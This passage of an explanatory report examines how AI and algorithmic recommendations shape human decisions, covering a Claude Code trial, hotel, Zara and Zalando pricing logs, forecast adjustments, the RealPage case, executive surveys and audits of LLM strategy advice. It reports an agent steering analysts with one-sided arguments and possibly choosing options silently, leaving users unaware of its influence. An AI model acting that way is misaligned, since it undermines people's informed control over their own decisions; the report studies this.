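An analyst could leave out the agent without hiding its influence or forgetting it. The survey asked for reasons, and someone persuaded by an argument can honestly give that argument without saying where it came from. Some analysts might also have used the same arguments without the agent, since each option has familiar points in its favor, but this explanation is less convincing where their wording almost matched the agent's.

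Other answers show more directly that people were poor judges of the agent's influence. About 52% said the recommendation was more their own than the agent's, including 35% who called it mostly or entirely their own. According to RedUSERS's *Anthropic advierte sobre la influencia de los agentes en la toma de decisiones* (2026), the agent influenced these analysts as much as the others. Analysts who followed every analytical lean were also about as confident as those who departed from at least one, averaging 71 and 73 respectively on a scale from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (willing to stake their professional reputation).

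Estate agents who anchored on listing prices showed a similar gap. The Transmitter reports that students shown manipulated listing prices admitted the prices had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes from the Claude Code trial that people's own accounts give an incomplete picture of how much they relied on AI. If a board asked these analysts to explain their methods, they would give sound reasons, but the board probably wouldn't learn that the AI agent had supplied many of them.

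### An agent without assigned leans

The researchers also ran the agent without assigned leans, and it made the same five choices in 91% of runs. If the five choices were independent and equally consistent, it would have made its usual choice on each about 98% of the time, because 0.98⁵ is roughly 0.9. The problem the trial studied may therefore also arise in companies, even though they don't assign their agents' preferences at random.

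In ordinary use, many analysts could therefore receive the same lean. If they followed it at the rates in the trial, the share making all four of the agent's preferred analytical choices would be:

0.92 × 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.81 = 0.55

If people working alone split evenly on every decision, only one in sixteen, or about 6%, would make that same set of choices. The calculation assumes that the decisions are independent and that analysts follow the default as readily as an assigned lean, but it shows how several analysts could appear to confirm one another's work when they had all accepted the same agent's preferences. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus. Analysts using different models would face the same risk if those models had similar defaults.

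### How far the results apply

The instruction to advocate for one side probably made the agent more influential than usual. KIberblick notes that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Without that instruction, an agent might describe both options and give the analyst a real choice. It might also pick one silently while writing the code, and the analyst might never notice there was a decision to make. The 91% figure shows that the agent's own choices are consistent, but not how strongly it would argue for them.

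The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to agriculture, and almost a third had no more than two years' experience in analysis. Someone who had run a cooperative for 20 years might have firm views on whether land or money is the scarcer resource and push back harder against the AI's recommendation on that decision. The trial also used a single task with synthetic data, and no real farmers stood to lose their advisory service. Its results are only indirect evidence about how executives choose a strategy for their own company.

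The researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had begun. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing their tests after seeing the results, and registering late weakens that protection. This matters little for the flip rate, which is far too large for a different choice of test to explain, but a small change in the analysis could move the p-value for the effect on the recommendation, 0.069, across the significance threshold.

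The researchers recruited 61 analysts, of whom 50 used the AI agent Claude Code and 11 chose not to. Reviewers who didn't know who had used AI found serious errors of method or code in 6 of the 11 analyses done without the agent (55%) and 3 of the 50 done with it (6%). The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it.

These figures don't show that the agent prevented errors. The 11 analysts who worked without it chose to do so, and they may have been less skilled or less motivated than the others. With only 11 people, a 95% confidence interval for their error rate runs from about 23% to 83%. RedUSERS reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, acknowledges that the groups are not directly comparable.

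*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while completing a data-science hiring test with the same AI tool. Participants who delegated more to the tool finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts completed less, but they more often broke the task into parts and checked the tool's output.

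An agent can reduce coding mistakes and still influence choices that have no right answer. A company could try to limit that influence, while still getting fewer mistakes, by having analysts make the main analytical decisions before the agent writes any code. The trial didn't test that arrangement.

### Anchoring, persuasion or indifference

KIberblick interprets the result as anchoring. The agent stated its preference before the analyst took a position on 77% of the decisions, so its choice was usually the first option mentioned. But the 38 cases in which analysts spoke first don't fit that explanation well. If the first option mentioned strongly anchored the decision, those analysts should have kept their own choice, yet they gave it up 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

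Persuasion explains those cases better. The agent gave honest arguments, and many analysts later repeated them. An analyst who hears a good case for yield per hectare and none for the alternative may reasonably choose yield per hectare. The problem is that the analyst didn't hear the case for the alternative, which could have been just as convincing.

Many analysts may also not have cared. On 39% of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When both options are acceptable and the cooperative is fictional, going along with the agent saves analysts effort and has no consequences for them. A real board would still be affected, because each choice could move the estimate across its threshold.

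Further trials could separate these explanations by changing one feature at a time:

| Change to the trial | If anchoring explains the influence | If persuasion does | If indifference does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent names its preferred option but gives no arguments | Little change | Weaker | Little change |
| Analysts study both options before the agent states a preference | Weaker | Little change | Little change |
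| Analysts learn that each choice could reverse the recommendation | Little change | Little change | Weaker |

The explanations can overlap, but the existing evidence supports persuasion and indifference more than anchoring, and the best remedy depends on the explanation. The researchers suggest that agents either ask for the user's view first or present the strongest case for both options. Asking first would help most against anchoring, but analysts who had already stated a view often abandoned it. Presenting both cases would address persuasion more directly. Neither remedy would have much effect on an analyst who doesn't care which option the agent picks, unless the analyst also learns how much the choice could change the recommendation.

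## Records of price, stock and forecast recommendations at work

The analysts in the Claude Code trial spent about an hour on a fictional program. Hotels, retailers and manufacturers have recorded how their staff respond to software recommendations over weeks, months or years, with real money at stake. The software is mostly older than today's language models, and it supplies a price, a quantity or a forecast with no supporting argument. The records show how often people change the recommended figure, and sometimes whether the change helped.

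### What a log can show

A typical log contains the recommendation, the user's action, the time and the outcome. Suppose planning software recommends a forecast of 140,000 units at 9:00, a planner saves 140,000 at 9:02, and the company later sells 118,000. The planner's decision counts toward the adherence rate, the share of recommendations that people carry out unchanged.

A planner's recorded forecast can match the software's recommendation for several reasons. The planner may have already worked out the same figure independently, in which case the recommendation had no influence. The planner may have had 60 other forecasts to approve and no time to check this one. The software may save its own figure unless somebody changes it, and the planner never looked. Or the planner may have disagreed but feared blame for overriding the recommendation. In the last three cases, the recommendation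 determined the forecast but didn't necessarily change what the planner believed about demand.

Overrides can be just as misleading. Suppose a planner would have forecast 100,000 units alone, but sees the system's forecast of 140,000 and changes it to 135,000. The log records an override, although the planner moved 35,000 of the 40,000 units toward the system's figure, a weight of advice of 0.875. If every planner did this, the adherence rate would be zero despite the system's very large influence.

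### Hotel managers who copy prices

Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, examined nine hotels that buy price recommendations from the same company. Eight are at resorts and one is in a city. They are family-run and have about 50 rooms each, so managers spend only a small part of their week on pricing. The data cover about 14 months and include almost 6 million daily price observations and about 60,000 bookings.

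The company's algorithm recommends a price for each room type and arrival date, based on bookings, competitors' prices, local events and other information. Managers can accept a set of recommendations with one click. To set a different price, they have to open another screen and type it in.

The recommendations changed about every seven days, but managers changed their prices only about every 35 days. When they did, they usually copied the recommendation exactly. The table covers cases where the price had matched the recommendation after the previous update, so any gap between the two was new.

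| Change in the recommendation since the last price update | Chance that the manager changes the price that day | Share of price changes that copy the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 4% | 84% |
| At least 10% | 14% | 95% |

The adherence rate depends heavily on whether one counts price changes or new recommendations. Managers copied the recommendation in 84% of their price changes. But they made only about one price change for every five changes in the recommendation, so they copied roughly 17% of the new recommendations.

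The second row of the table is surprising because managers who copied recommendations out of agreement might be expected to be warier of large changes. Garcia and colleagues attribute the pattern to managers' limited time. Only managers with time to spare respond to a small change in the recommendation, and some of them work out their own price. When the change is large, busy managers respond too, and they choose the quickest option.

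Their model separates the effort of paying attention to a price from the effort of working out a better one. The best price change is *x* + *y* + *z*. Only the algorithm has the information *x*. The manager thinks of *y* on looking at the price, for example that the hotel's chef is on leave, and can find *z* only by thinking harder. After seeing the recommended change *r*, the manager decides whether to pay attention to the price and learn *y*. The manager can then copy *r*, or think harder to learn *z* and set any price.

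The model assumes that managers know the algorithm exaggerates. They treat a recommended change of *r* as evidence for a change of only *λr*, where *λ* is less than 1. A manager who has paid attention copies the recommendation if:

(*r* − *λr* − *y*)² + (variance of *z*) < cost of thinking harder

The left side is the expected squared error from copying. Suppose the algorithm recommends a 12% increase and *λ* is 0.83, the estimate for the nine hotels together. The manager takes the recommendation as evidence for an increase of about 10%. If the manager thinks of nothing else that affects the price, copying overshoots by 2 points, and the first term is 4. If the chef's absence lowers the best price by 8 points, copying overshoots by 10 points, and the first term is 100. The manager is then much more likely to work out a different price.

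Garcia and colleagues' model includes a cost of paying attention and a cost of working out a price. They chose these costs and the model's other values to best reproduce seven patterns in the data, including how often managers changed prices and how often they copied the recommendation. The model needs both costs. If working out a price had no cost, for instance, managers would never copy. The estimated cost of working out a price is about ten times the cost of paying attention.

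The model can therefore explain an 84% copying rate without anchoring, because a manager who copies to save time may still believe that another price would be better. But it doesn't rule anchoring out, because it assumes that managers interpret the recommendations correctly and so can't detect a manager who gives them too much weight.

### Why a vendor might exaggerate

When managers typed in their own prices, a recommended change of 10% led to an average change of only about 7.25%. Garcia and colleagues interpret this as evidence that managers expect the algorithm's recommendations to be exaggerated. The vendor has a reason to exaggerate, because it attracts customers by advertising how much it raises hotels' revenue and doesn't pay for managers' time. If the best estimate is a 10% increase, recommending 12% will get more managers to act. But managers who copy the recommendation will set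 the price too high, which limits how much the vendor can profitably exaggerate.

Dividing 10 by 7.25 suggests that the algorithm exaggerates by a factor of almost 1.4. That is too high, because managers mostly typed in a price when their own information contradicted the recommendation, which pulled the average down. After allowing for this, Garcia and colleagues estimate a factor of 1.2.

The researchers didn't have access to the algorithm, so they inferred the exaggeration from how managers responded. But managers who anchored on the old price would also move only part of the way toward the recommendation. If the room costs €100 and the algorithm recommends €110, a manager might settle on €107 because the recommendation seems inflated, or because €110 feels far from the current price. The vendor could distinguish these explanations by comparing its recommendations with its own unexaggerated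 estimates.

In the model, the hotels would also earn more if the algorithm set the prices. Compared with never changing prices, the existing arrangement avoided only about 1% to 3% of the losses from mispricing, while full automation would avoid 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. Managers could know more than the algorithm, whose information accounts for only 4% to 36% of the variation in the best price, but they rarely had time to use what they knew. About 80% of the gain from automation would come from changing prices more often. These figures depend on the model, because no hotel tried full automation and nobody observed the best prices.

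The logs can be useful even when they don't show what managers believe. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2022) uses managers' delays in changing prices to help estimate how strongly demand responds to price.

### Old habits at Zara

At the fashion chain Zara, one manager in each country decides every week how far to mark down groups of clothes during clearance sales. Zara's software forecasts demand and recommends the prices that should bring in the most revenue, and the log contains the manager's decision for each recommendation. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) analyzed 22,180 of these decisions from the winter 2010 sales in 56 countries. Managers in countries where Zara owned the stores had to use the system but could override its prices, while franchise managers could ignore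 the system.

| | Zara's own stores | Franchises |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |
| Average size of an override | about 30% of the recommended price | about 32% of the recommended price |

Zara's pricing software often recommended leaving a price unchanged, and managers cut it anyway. The median recommended markdown was zero, while managers' median markdown was about 20%. Before Zara introduced the software, managers had cut prices when stock seemed unlikely to sell out by the end of the sales, or when merging two price groups would leave them with fewer prices to set. They apparently kept doing so. Each additional week that the stock was likely to last raised the chance of an override by about 0.9 percentage points. Zara paid managers in proportion to revenue, so they had no obvious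 financial reason to put clearing stock ahead of revenue.

So managers may have been more attached to their old rule than to the new recommendations. But Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca point out that the log can't show what happened when a manager accepted a price. The manager may already have had that price in mind, or may have dropped another one after seeing the recommendation.

Each additional price that managers had to set within a product group made them 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the system at Zara's own stores, but 1.5 points less likely at franchises. Some busy people accept the software's recommendation and others fall back on a familiar rule, so a company can't assume that high adherence means its staff are short of time.

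The display also affected adherence. In 2011 Zara began showing managers the revenue measure that the software was maximizing, but this had no clear effect. In 2012 it added the previous year's figure for comparison, and franchise managers' adherence rose by about 9.5 points relative to managers at Zara's own stores. Zara made each change everywhere at once, so something else may have contributed. Adherence rose most among the franchise managers who had followed the system least, and fell among those who had followed it most. Some of that pattern is probably chance, since people with unusually high or low scores tend to score closer to the average next time.

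These data can't show how much revenue each override gained or lost, because nobody knows how the clothes would have sold at the recommended price. Caro and Gallien (2011) tested the system as a whole in a controlled experiment in Belgium and Ireland in 2008, and found that the new pricing process raised clearance revenue by about 6% compared with the old manual one.

### Testing whether overrides help

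A company can test whether overrides help by randomly allowing some and blocking others. An American car parts retailer did this with overrides by its merchants, the head-office buyers who decide which products each store carries. Kesavan and Kushwaha analyzed the results in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*.

The experiment covered 4,397 products that the software recommended removing from stores but merchants wanted to keep. For each product, the retailer followed the software in about 15% of the stores and the merchant in the rest. Overall, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They increased it for products in the growth stage but reduced it for mature and declining ones, probably because the software had less sales history for newer products, which made the merchants' knowledge more useful.

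The experiment included only products on which the merchant and the software disagreed, so it did not measure how often merchants disagreed or whether they were right to accept other recommendations. According to FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, managers at a parts retailer overrode about 48% of stocking recommendations in one product category. They made the right decision 53% of the time, either by following a sound recommendation or by changing an unsound one in the right direction.

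The online fashion retailer Zalando ran two similar experiments on prices. Its algorithm sets prices automatically, but managers can override them with larger discounts, and did so for about 7% of daily prices. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) ranked these overrides by comparing the expected profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's price. They then blocked a random selection from the worst-ranked half, which covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries, for 15 days. The managers didn't know about the experiment. Blocking their overrides raised prices by about 30% and reduced revenue by 60%, but profit rose sharply.

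The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and included overrides of every predicted quality. Among products with an override, blocking it raised prices by about 14% and reduced revenue by 38%. Blocking had no clear effect on profit on average, but overrides that the ranking had placed in the better half increased profit. Managers applied the same discount in every country, which probably made some overrides worse, but they also knew about fashion trends that the algorithm couldn't detect. Both experiments lasted about two weeks, too short to show whether Zalando later had to discount the unsold clothes even more.

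A company can learn from such an experiment which overrides to allow, but not how much its recommendations influence people. The car-parts retailer and Zalando varied only what happened after people had decided. To measure the influence, they would have had to vary what people saw, as the Claude Code trial did.

### Adjusting demand forecasts

Demand forecasts are easier to check than prices, because a company can compare both the software's figure and the planner's with actual sales. For *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. All four used statistical forecasting software, and their staff could adjust its figures.

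On average, the companies adjusted 75% of the forecasts. The food company adjusted 91%, while the retailer, whose four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week, adjusted only about 8%. The retailer's low rate probably reflects a lack of time more than trust in the software. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings adjust fewer forecasts as the meeting goes on and they tire. If so, a forecast's place on the agenda affects whether people follow the software.

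At the three companies other than the retailer, adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Large adjustments tended to help, probably because people made them only when they had good information. Small ones made little difference and sometimes made forecasts less accurate. Downward adjustments improved accuracy much more than upward ones. More than a third of the upward adjustments went in the wrong direction: sales came in below the software's original forecast. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, for example about how well a promotion would work. If the three companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the average error would have fallen by more than 20 points.

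Records like these allow a partial test for anchoring. Suppose the software forecasts 140,000 units for many similar products, and planners lower each forecast to 120,000. If sales average 100,000, the planners moved in the right direction but only half as far as they should have, as one would expect if they anchored on the software's figure. If sales average 135,000, they moved four times as far as they should have.

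The upward adjustments at the three companies look more like the second case. Staying too close to the software was not the planners' main problem there. But the test can't show whether planners anchored on the forecasts they left alone, and fear of blame may also lead a planner to adjust too little.

The retailer's results show how easily an outsider can misread a log. Its upward adjustments appeared to double the average error, from 32% to 65%. But the forecasters were often choosing a figure high enough that the stores would rarely run out, rather than predicting the most likely sales. If the software forecast 500 units, they might enter 550, which may be too high as a forecast but could be a sensible amount of stock.

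### RealPage and competing landlords

Garcia and colleagues chose hotels with no next-door neighbor that used the same vendor, to reduce the chance that shared recommendations had led to collusion. Many competing American landlords, by contrast, have used software from one company, RealPage, to set rents.

In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage. They alleged that the company's software used confidential rent and lease data from landlords to recommend rents to those landlords' competitors. They also alleged that the company made its recommendations easier to accept than to reject. Landlords could have the software accept recommendations automatically, while staff who wanted to charge a different rent had to justify it. Former RealPage employees had told the news organization ProPublica in 2022 that landlords adopted as many as 90% of the recommendations. RealPage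 denied breaking the law and said that landlords were free to set their own rents.

Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how often the recommendations changed landlords' minds. But tenants pay a recommended rent whatever the landlord's reason for accepting it. The antitrust case was about how competitors shared information and set rents, and it didn't depend on whether landlords anchored on the recommendations.

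In November 2025, the Justice Department proposed a settlement that would bar RealPage's software from using competitors' confidential data when recommending rents. The company could still train its models on such data if it was at least 12 months old. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign features that limited rent decreases or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor. The company didn't admit wrongdoing, and a settlement is not a court's finding that the allegations were true.

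Economists have estimated the effect on rents separately from the lawsuit. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that landlords with pricing software raised rents more in strong markets and cut them more in weak ones, which suggests the software helped them respond to demand. They also found evidence of coordination, which they estimated added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected apartment. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers put the average cost of coordination at $70 a month for apartments whose landlords used such software. Both estimates rely on models of what landlords would have charged if they had competed independently. Neither shows how much of the increase came from landlords accepting rents they would otherwise have considered too high.

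### From routine prices to rare decisions

Few strategic choices resemble setting a hotel's room prices. A hotel manager has hundreds of prices to watch and little time for each, while a board may spend months on one acquisition. Lack of time should therefore explain less of a board's agreement with an AI system than of a hotel manager's. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe pricing as a short-term decision, distinct from longer-term strategy. Acquisitions are also hard to undo, whereas Zara can cut a price again the following week.

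Because stocking decisions repeat, a merchant who stocks thousands of parts can also learn which recommendations tend to be wrong, and the retailer can test randomly chosen overrides by the merchant. Organizations make strategic choices too rarely to do either.

The results on overrides are mixed. Merchants improved on the software for growing products, and many strategic choices also involve new products or markets with little sales history. That would favor giving managers room to depart from a recommendation. But forecasters at the companies Fildes and Goodwin studied were too optimistic when they raised forecasts, and a team that wants its project funded has even more reason to be optimistic.

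Routine recommendations also feed into strategic choices. If a planner approves a forecast of 140,000 units because there is no time to check it, the directors who decide the size of the production line may take it for the planner's own judgment. A company that buys pricing software also has to decide whether to accept its recommendations automatically and who may override them. That decision is itself strategic, because the company makes it once and it then affects thousands of prices.

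## Surveys, interviews and usage records

Evidence on how much AI advice influences strategic choices comes mostly from surveys, interviews with managers, and records of what firms use AI for. This is because an executive who asks a chatbot about an acquisition leaves only a record of the conversation, which the company may never connect to the final decision, whereas pricing software records each recommendation and what the user did with it. Many senior people use AI at work, and some say they trust it more than they trust themselves, but the share of strategic choices that AI advice shapes is unknown.

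### How many senior people use AI

In *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, Makridis (2026) used Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 US employees to track AI use from 2023 to early 2026. By then, just over 40% of senior leaders used AI frequently, about twice the rate among employees who don't manage anyone.

Records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organizations, seem to show the opposite. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI employees and contractors, found that executives sent fewer messages a week than other active users at the same firm. Early-career workers and trainees sent eight or nine more than average. The two findings are compatible, because the usage records leave out everyone who doesn't use the product. Senior leaders may be more likely to use AI but ask it fewer questions.

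The number of messages is also a poor measure of their importance. Suppose 1,000 people at a company each send 30 messages a week, and over three months the directors send 40 messages about whether to buy a rival. Those 40 messages are about 0.01% of the total, even if the acquisition is the company's largest decision in a decade.

### Trusting AI over one's own judgment

*Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026), an Axios article, reports a survey by Charter, a research and media company that covers the workplace. In August 2026, Charter surveyed 5,002 US office workers who used AI at work and whose companies had at least 100 employees.

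| Group | Number surveyed | Trust AI more than their own judgment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 503 | 32.8% | 29% to 37% |
| Managers | 1,547 | 34.8% | 32% to 37% |
| Individual contributors | 2,952 | 16.3% | 15% to 18% |

The intervals assume that Charter surveyed a random sample of such workers. The executives include vice presidents, owners and founders, some of whom may have little say over strategy.

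Executives were twice as likely as individual contributors to trust AI over themselves, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Charter also wrote that executives use AI to reduce mental effort "more than anyone", but managers gave that answer slightly more often than executives did.

Peck's article paraphrases the question instead of quoting it, so it's unclear what kind of judgment people had in mind. Chatterji and colleagues found that executives were relatively likely to ask ChatGPT for topic overviews, facts and figures, and help with legal, financial or tax matters. An executive may know little about these subjects and have good reason to trust AI more. They might answer yes while thinking of a tax rule, yet rely on their own judgment for an acquisition. Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, suggests that AI may also suit executives' work better. He says it is good at producing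 executive summaries, but not necessarily at solving the specific problems that individual contributors more often face.

The survey also left out people who don't use AI at work. If a quarter of executives don't use it, and none of them trust it over their own judgment, the share among all executives would be about 25% instead of 33%.

Even a precise answer about trust wouldn't show how much weight executives give to a recommendation. Someone whose typical error is half the AI's is right to trust the AI less than their own judgment, but should still give its forecast a weight of 0.2 if the AI's errors are unrelated to their own. So an executive who answers no to Charter's question may still follow AI advice to some extent, and would be right to do so. Peck notes that the survey didn't measure whether executives follow AI's advice on consequential decisions. Asking them might not give a reliable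 answer, since analysts in the Claude Code trial misjudged how much the agent influenced them.

SAP, which sells business software, sponsored a survey of 300 top executives at US companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. According to Pipeline's *SAP Unveils Surprising C-Suite AI Research*, 44% said insights from AI would lead them to override a decision they had already planned, and 38% said they would trust AI to make business decisions for them. The first figure doesn't necessarily mean that 44% trust AI over themselves, as the announcement claims. A planning team could cancel a launch because an AI tool found a safety recall, for example, without having much trust in the tool.

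Small differences in wording can also change what a figure means. Fortune (2025) reports that 74% of the executives in SAP's survey had more confidence in AI for business advice than in colleagues or friends. Pipeline gives the same percentage but says "family and friends". An executive could have more confidence in AI than in family and friends for business advice, yet still prefer a colleague's advice to the AI's.

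A survey for SAS, another software company, asked 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries about AI agents. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports that close to 90% work at organizations where agents have a part in decisions, while 66% expressed trust in them. Any decision-making role would count toward the 90%, from approving small refunds to ranking acquisition targets.

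### What firms use AI for

Usage records don't depend on people's memory or on how they interpret a question. Chatterji and colleagues used an automated classifier to sort 8.7 million ChatGPT Enterprise messages from 973 organizations into 60 kinds of task. The messages were sent about six months after each organization adopted the product. More than half of weekly active users asked for help with documentation or technical writing, and nearly half with technical digital work. Large shares also used ChatGPT for business research, planning, data analysis, and financial or tax questions.

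The paper lists no category for strategy or for choosing between options. The classifier puts each message in a single category, so if the planning team asks whether to launch nationally or run a pilot, its question might count as market research or as financial advice. The paper's "planning" category may not cover business plans either, because it is listed as a type of coding task. The records therefore show that firms use ChatGPT for work that can inform strategic choices, but not how often they ask it which option to choose.

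Usage records also can't show how people use an AI's output after the conversation ends, a limit Anthropic (2025) noted in its own data when it introduced a tool for interviewing people. If the planning team asks for a demand forecast, the log looks the same whether the team builds a production line based on the forecast or ignores it.

The records don't cover personal accounts or other companies' AI systems, so they would miss a director discussing a confidential merger with a chatbot at home. The firms they cover are also unusually large. Among US public companies, those with ChatGPT Enterprise had a median revenue of about $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million for the rest. Use is also changing quickly, with total output from ChatGPT Enterprise growing sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026.

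Companies can also build AI into their own software. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reports that 77% of companies' use of Claude in this way involved automation, often by handing over a whole task. Anthropic's underlying report found that this use was concentrated in coding, and that office and administrative tasks were also more common than in its chatbot. The high rate of delegation is therefore weak evidence that companies let AI choose their strategy.

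### When AI advice enters a decision

AI advice can influence a strategic choice well before anyone compares the options, or only after the choice is final. In the planning team's case, it could enter at any of these stages:

| Stage | What the AI might do |
|---|---|
| Framing the problem | Treat the launch as a question of how many units to make, so nobody asks whether to launch this year |
| Gathering evidence | Choose which past launches to compare with this one |
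| Listing options | Suggest a national launch and a pilot, but not licensing |
| Comparing options | Recommend the national launch |
| Justifying the choice | Write the case for the board after the team has decided |

Experiments such as those on credit ratings and pensions fix the question and the options in advance, so they can't detect whether AI influences how people frame a problem or which options they consider. The World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026), an opinion article by Alexandra Dobra-Kiel, argues that this earlier influence is the greater strategic risk. In its example, a strategy team considering a new market asks AI to analyze trends, competitors and customer demand. Within minutes the AI produces a few promising directions, and the company's leaders spend their meeting evaluating them instead of defining the opportunity.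 The leaders could test those options rigorously without asking whether they are the right ones to consider.

Dobra-Kiel argues that AI can produce a plausible account of a problem with almost no effort, but criticizing that account takes as much work as before, so people have less reason to look for another. This is reasonable, but the article has no data on how often it happens. AI could also broaden the discussion. A team that would have considered only a national launch and a pilot might learn about licensing from a chatbot.

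Interviews provide some evidence that managers use AI early in their decision-making. Kohl (2026) interviewed 11 managers in February 2026 for *How Managers Make Sense of AI Versus Human Advice*, a master's thesis at Universidade Católica Portuguesa. The managers mainly used AI to structure their thinking, generate options and speed up early analysis. They relied on it more for routine tasks than for strategic or high-stakes decisions, and described the final decision as a human responsibility.

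These managers saw their approach as a way to keep control, whereas Dobra-Kiel would see a risk in it. Both could be right, since a manager can choose independently from a list that the AI has already narrowed. The managers' lower reliance on AI for strategic decisions is compatible with Charter's survey, because the survey asked about trust in general and included only AI users.

Eleven interviews can identify ways managers use AI, but not how common each one is. Even if Kohl had chosen the managers at random and all 11 had said that people always make the final decision, up to about 24% of managers could still do otherwise (the upper 95% confidence limit).

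Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is a larger interview study, with 66 interviews at 58 of Anthropic's own customers, all companies that use Claude. According to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026), Anthropic selected the companies for variety, from hedge funds to trucking companies, and they aren't a representative sample. The study is mainly about hiring and how companies reorganize work. Two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI. Hiring less can be a strategic choice about AI, but it doesn't mean that an AI recommended it.

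Some of the interviews touch on how AI supplies evidence for decisions. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) describes a company that decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could query its databases themselves with AI. Suppose an executive asks how many customers the company lost last year. A junior analyst might ask whether customers who paused their subscriptions count as lost, while an AI system might choose a definition without mentioning it. Neely adds that junior analysts learn what to question in the results by writing and defending such queries, so the company may also have fewer people who can spot a bad number.

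At another company, the chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast rested on outdated assumptions, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026). Interviews can uncover an error like this only if somebody noticed it. If nobody had, the officer would have had nothing to report, and the forecast might have determined an investment.

AI can also give one option an advantage without recommending it. Elliott told Peck about technology executives who use AI to build a product prototype over a weekend, then expect their teams to turn it into a working product quickly. Even if the executive came up with the idea without AI, colleagues can try the prototype, while rival ideas exist only as descriptions. The prototype may also make the remaining work look easier than it is.

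AI's involvement is hardest to trace when managers justify a decision. Kohl's managers restated AI output in their own words and with their own reasons so that colleagues would accept the decision, particularly when the decision was highly visible. A board could therefore hear an argument that came from an AI and attribute it to the manager. Conversely, a manager who has already chosen a national launch might ask ChatGPT to write the case for it. The AI then had no effect on the manager's choice, though its writing may help persuade the board. In the usage records, this request would probably count as documentation or persuasion, without showing whether the manager had already decided.

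### Why the share of decisions is unknown

To estimate what share of strategic choices AI changes, researchers would need to know how often people consult it on such choices and how often its advice changes what they choose. If companies consult AI on 20% of their strategic choices and it changes 10% of those, it changes 2% of all strategic choices. If they consult it on 80% and it changes half of those, it changes 40%. The surveys count people, the usage records count messages, and the interviews collect anecdotes. Because none of them counts decisions, they are compatible with either figure.

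To estimate how often companies consult AI, researchers could pick 200 acquisitions and product launches at random from the board minutes of many companies, then use chat records and early drafts to find at what stage anyone first consulted AI. With a sample of 200, the estimated share of decisions involving AI would be within about 7 percentage points of the true figure if the records were complete. Missing conversations on personal accounts would make the estimate too low. It would be harder to find out how often the advice changed the outcome, because no record shows what the board would have chosen without it.

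## Tests of whether AI models give every firm the same advice

Researchers rarely see what an executive asks an AI about an acquisition, but they can ask the models similar questions and check whether different companies would get the same recommendation. These audits involve no managers, so they can't show whether companies would follow the advice.

### How an audit works

Suppose an auditor asks a model whether a company should launch a product nationally or run a pilot in one region. Because the model's answer can change from one run to the next, the auditor asks 50 times, in separate conversations. A model equally likely to give either answer would pick the national launch between 18 and 32 times in about 97% of such tests, so 45 picks would be clear evidence that the model leans toward it. The auditor then changes one feature of the test at a time.

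| What changes | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|
| The model | Whether companies with different AI suppliers get the same advice |
| The company described | Whether the advice depends on the company's situation |
| The wording | Whether trivial differences in phrasing change the advice |
| The order of the options | Whether the model favors an option or only its position |

A reworded question has to keep its original meaning. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives examples for a question about which of two business models is more likely to succeed from an investor's viewpoint. One version moves the phrase about the investor to the end of the sentence, and another replaces "likely" with "probable".

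The order in which options are listed can affect which one a model recommends. Suppose the model picks the national launch 90% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average across the two orders is 70%, but an auditor who always listed the national launch first would report 90%. *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, one person's audit of 42 models, found effects of order and wording even when the options were two meaningless labels.

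### The strategic-advice audit

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, a Harvard Business Review article, audited seven AI systems on seven strategic choices:

| One option | The alternative |
|---|---|
| Explore new markets and breakthroughs | Exploit the existing business |
| Centralize authority | Decentralize it |
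| Short-term performance | Long-term performance |
| Compete with rivals | Collaborate with them |
| Radical innovation | Incremental innovation |
| Differentiate the product | Commoditize it and compete on cost |
| Automate work | Augment workers with technology |

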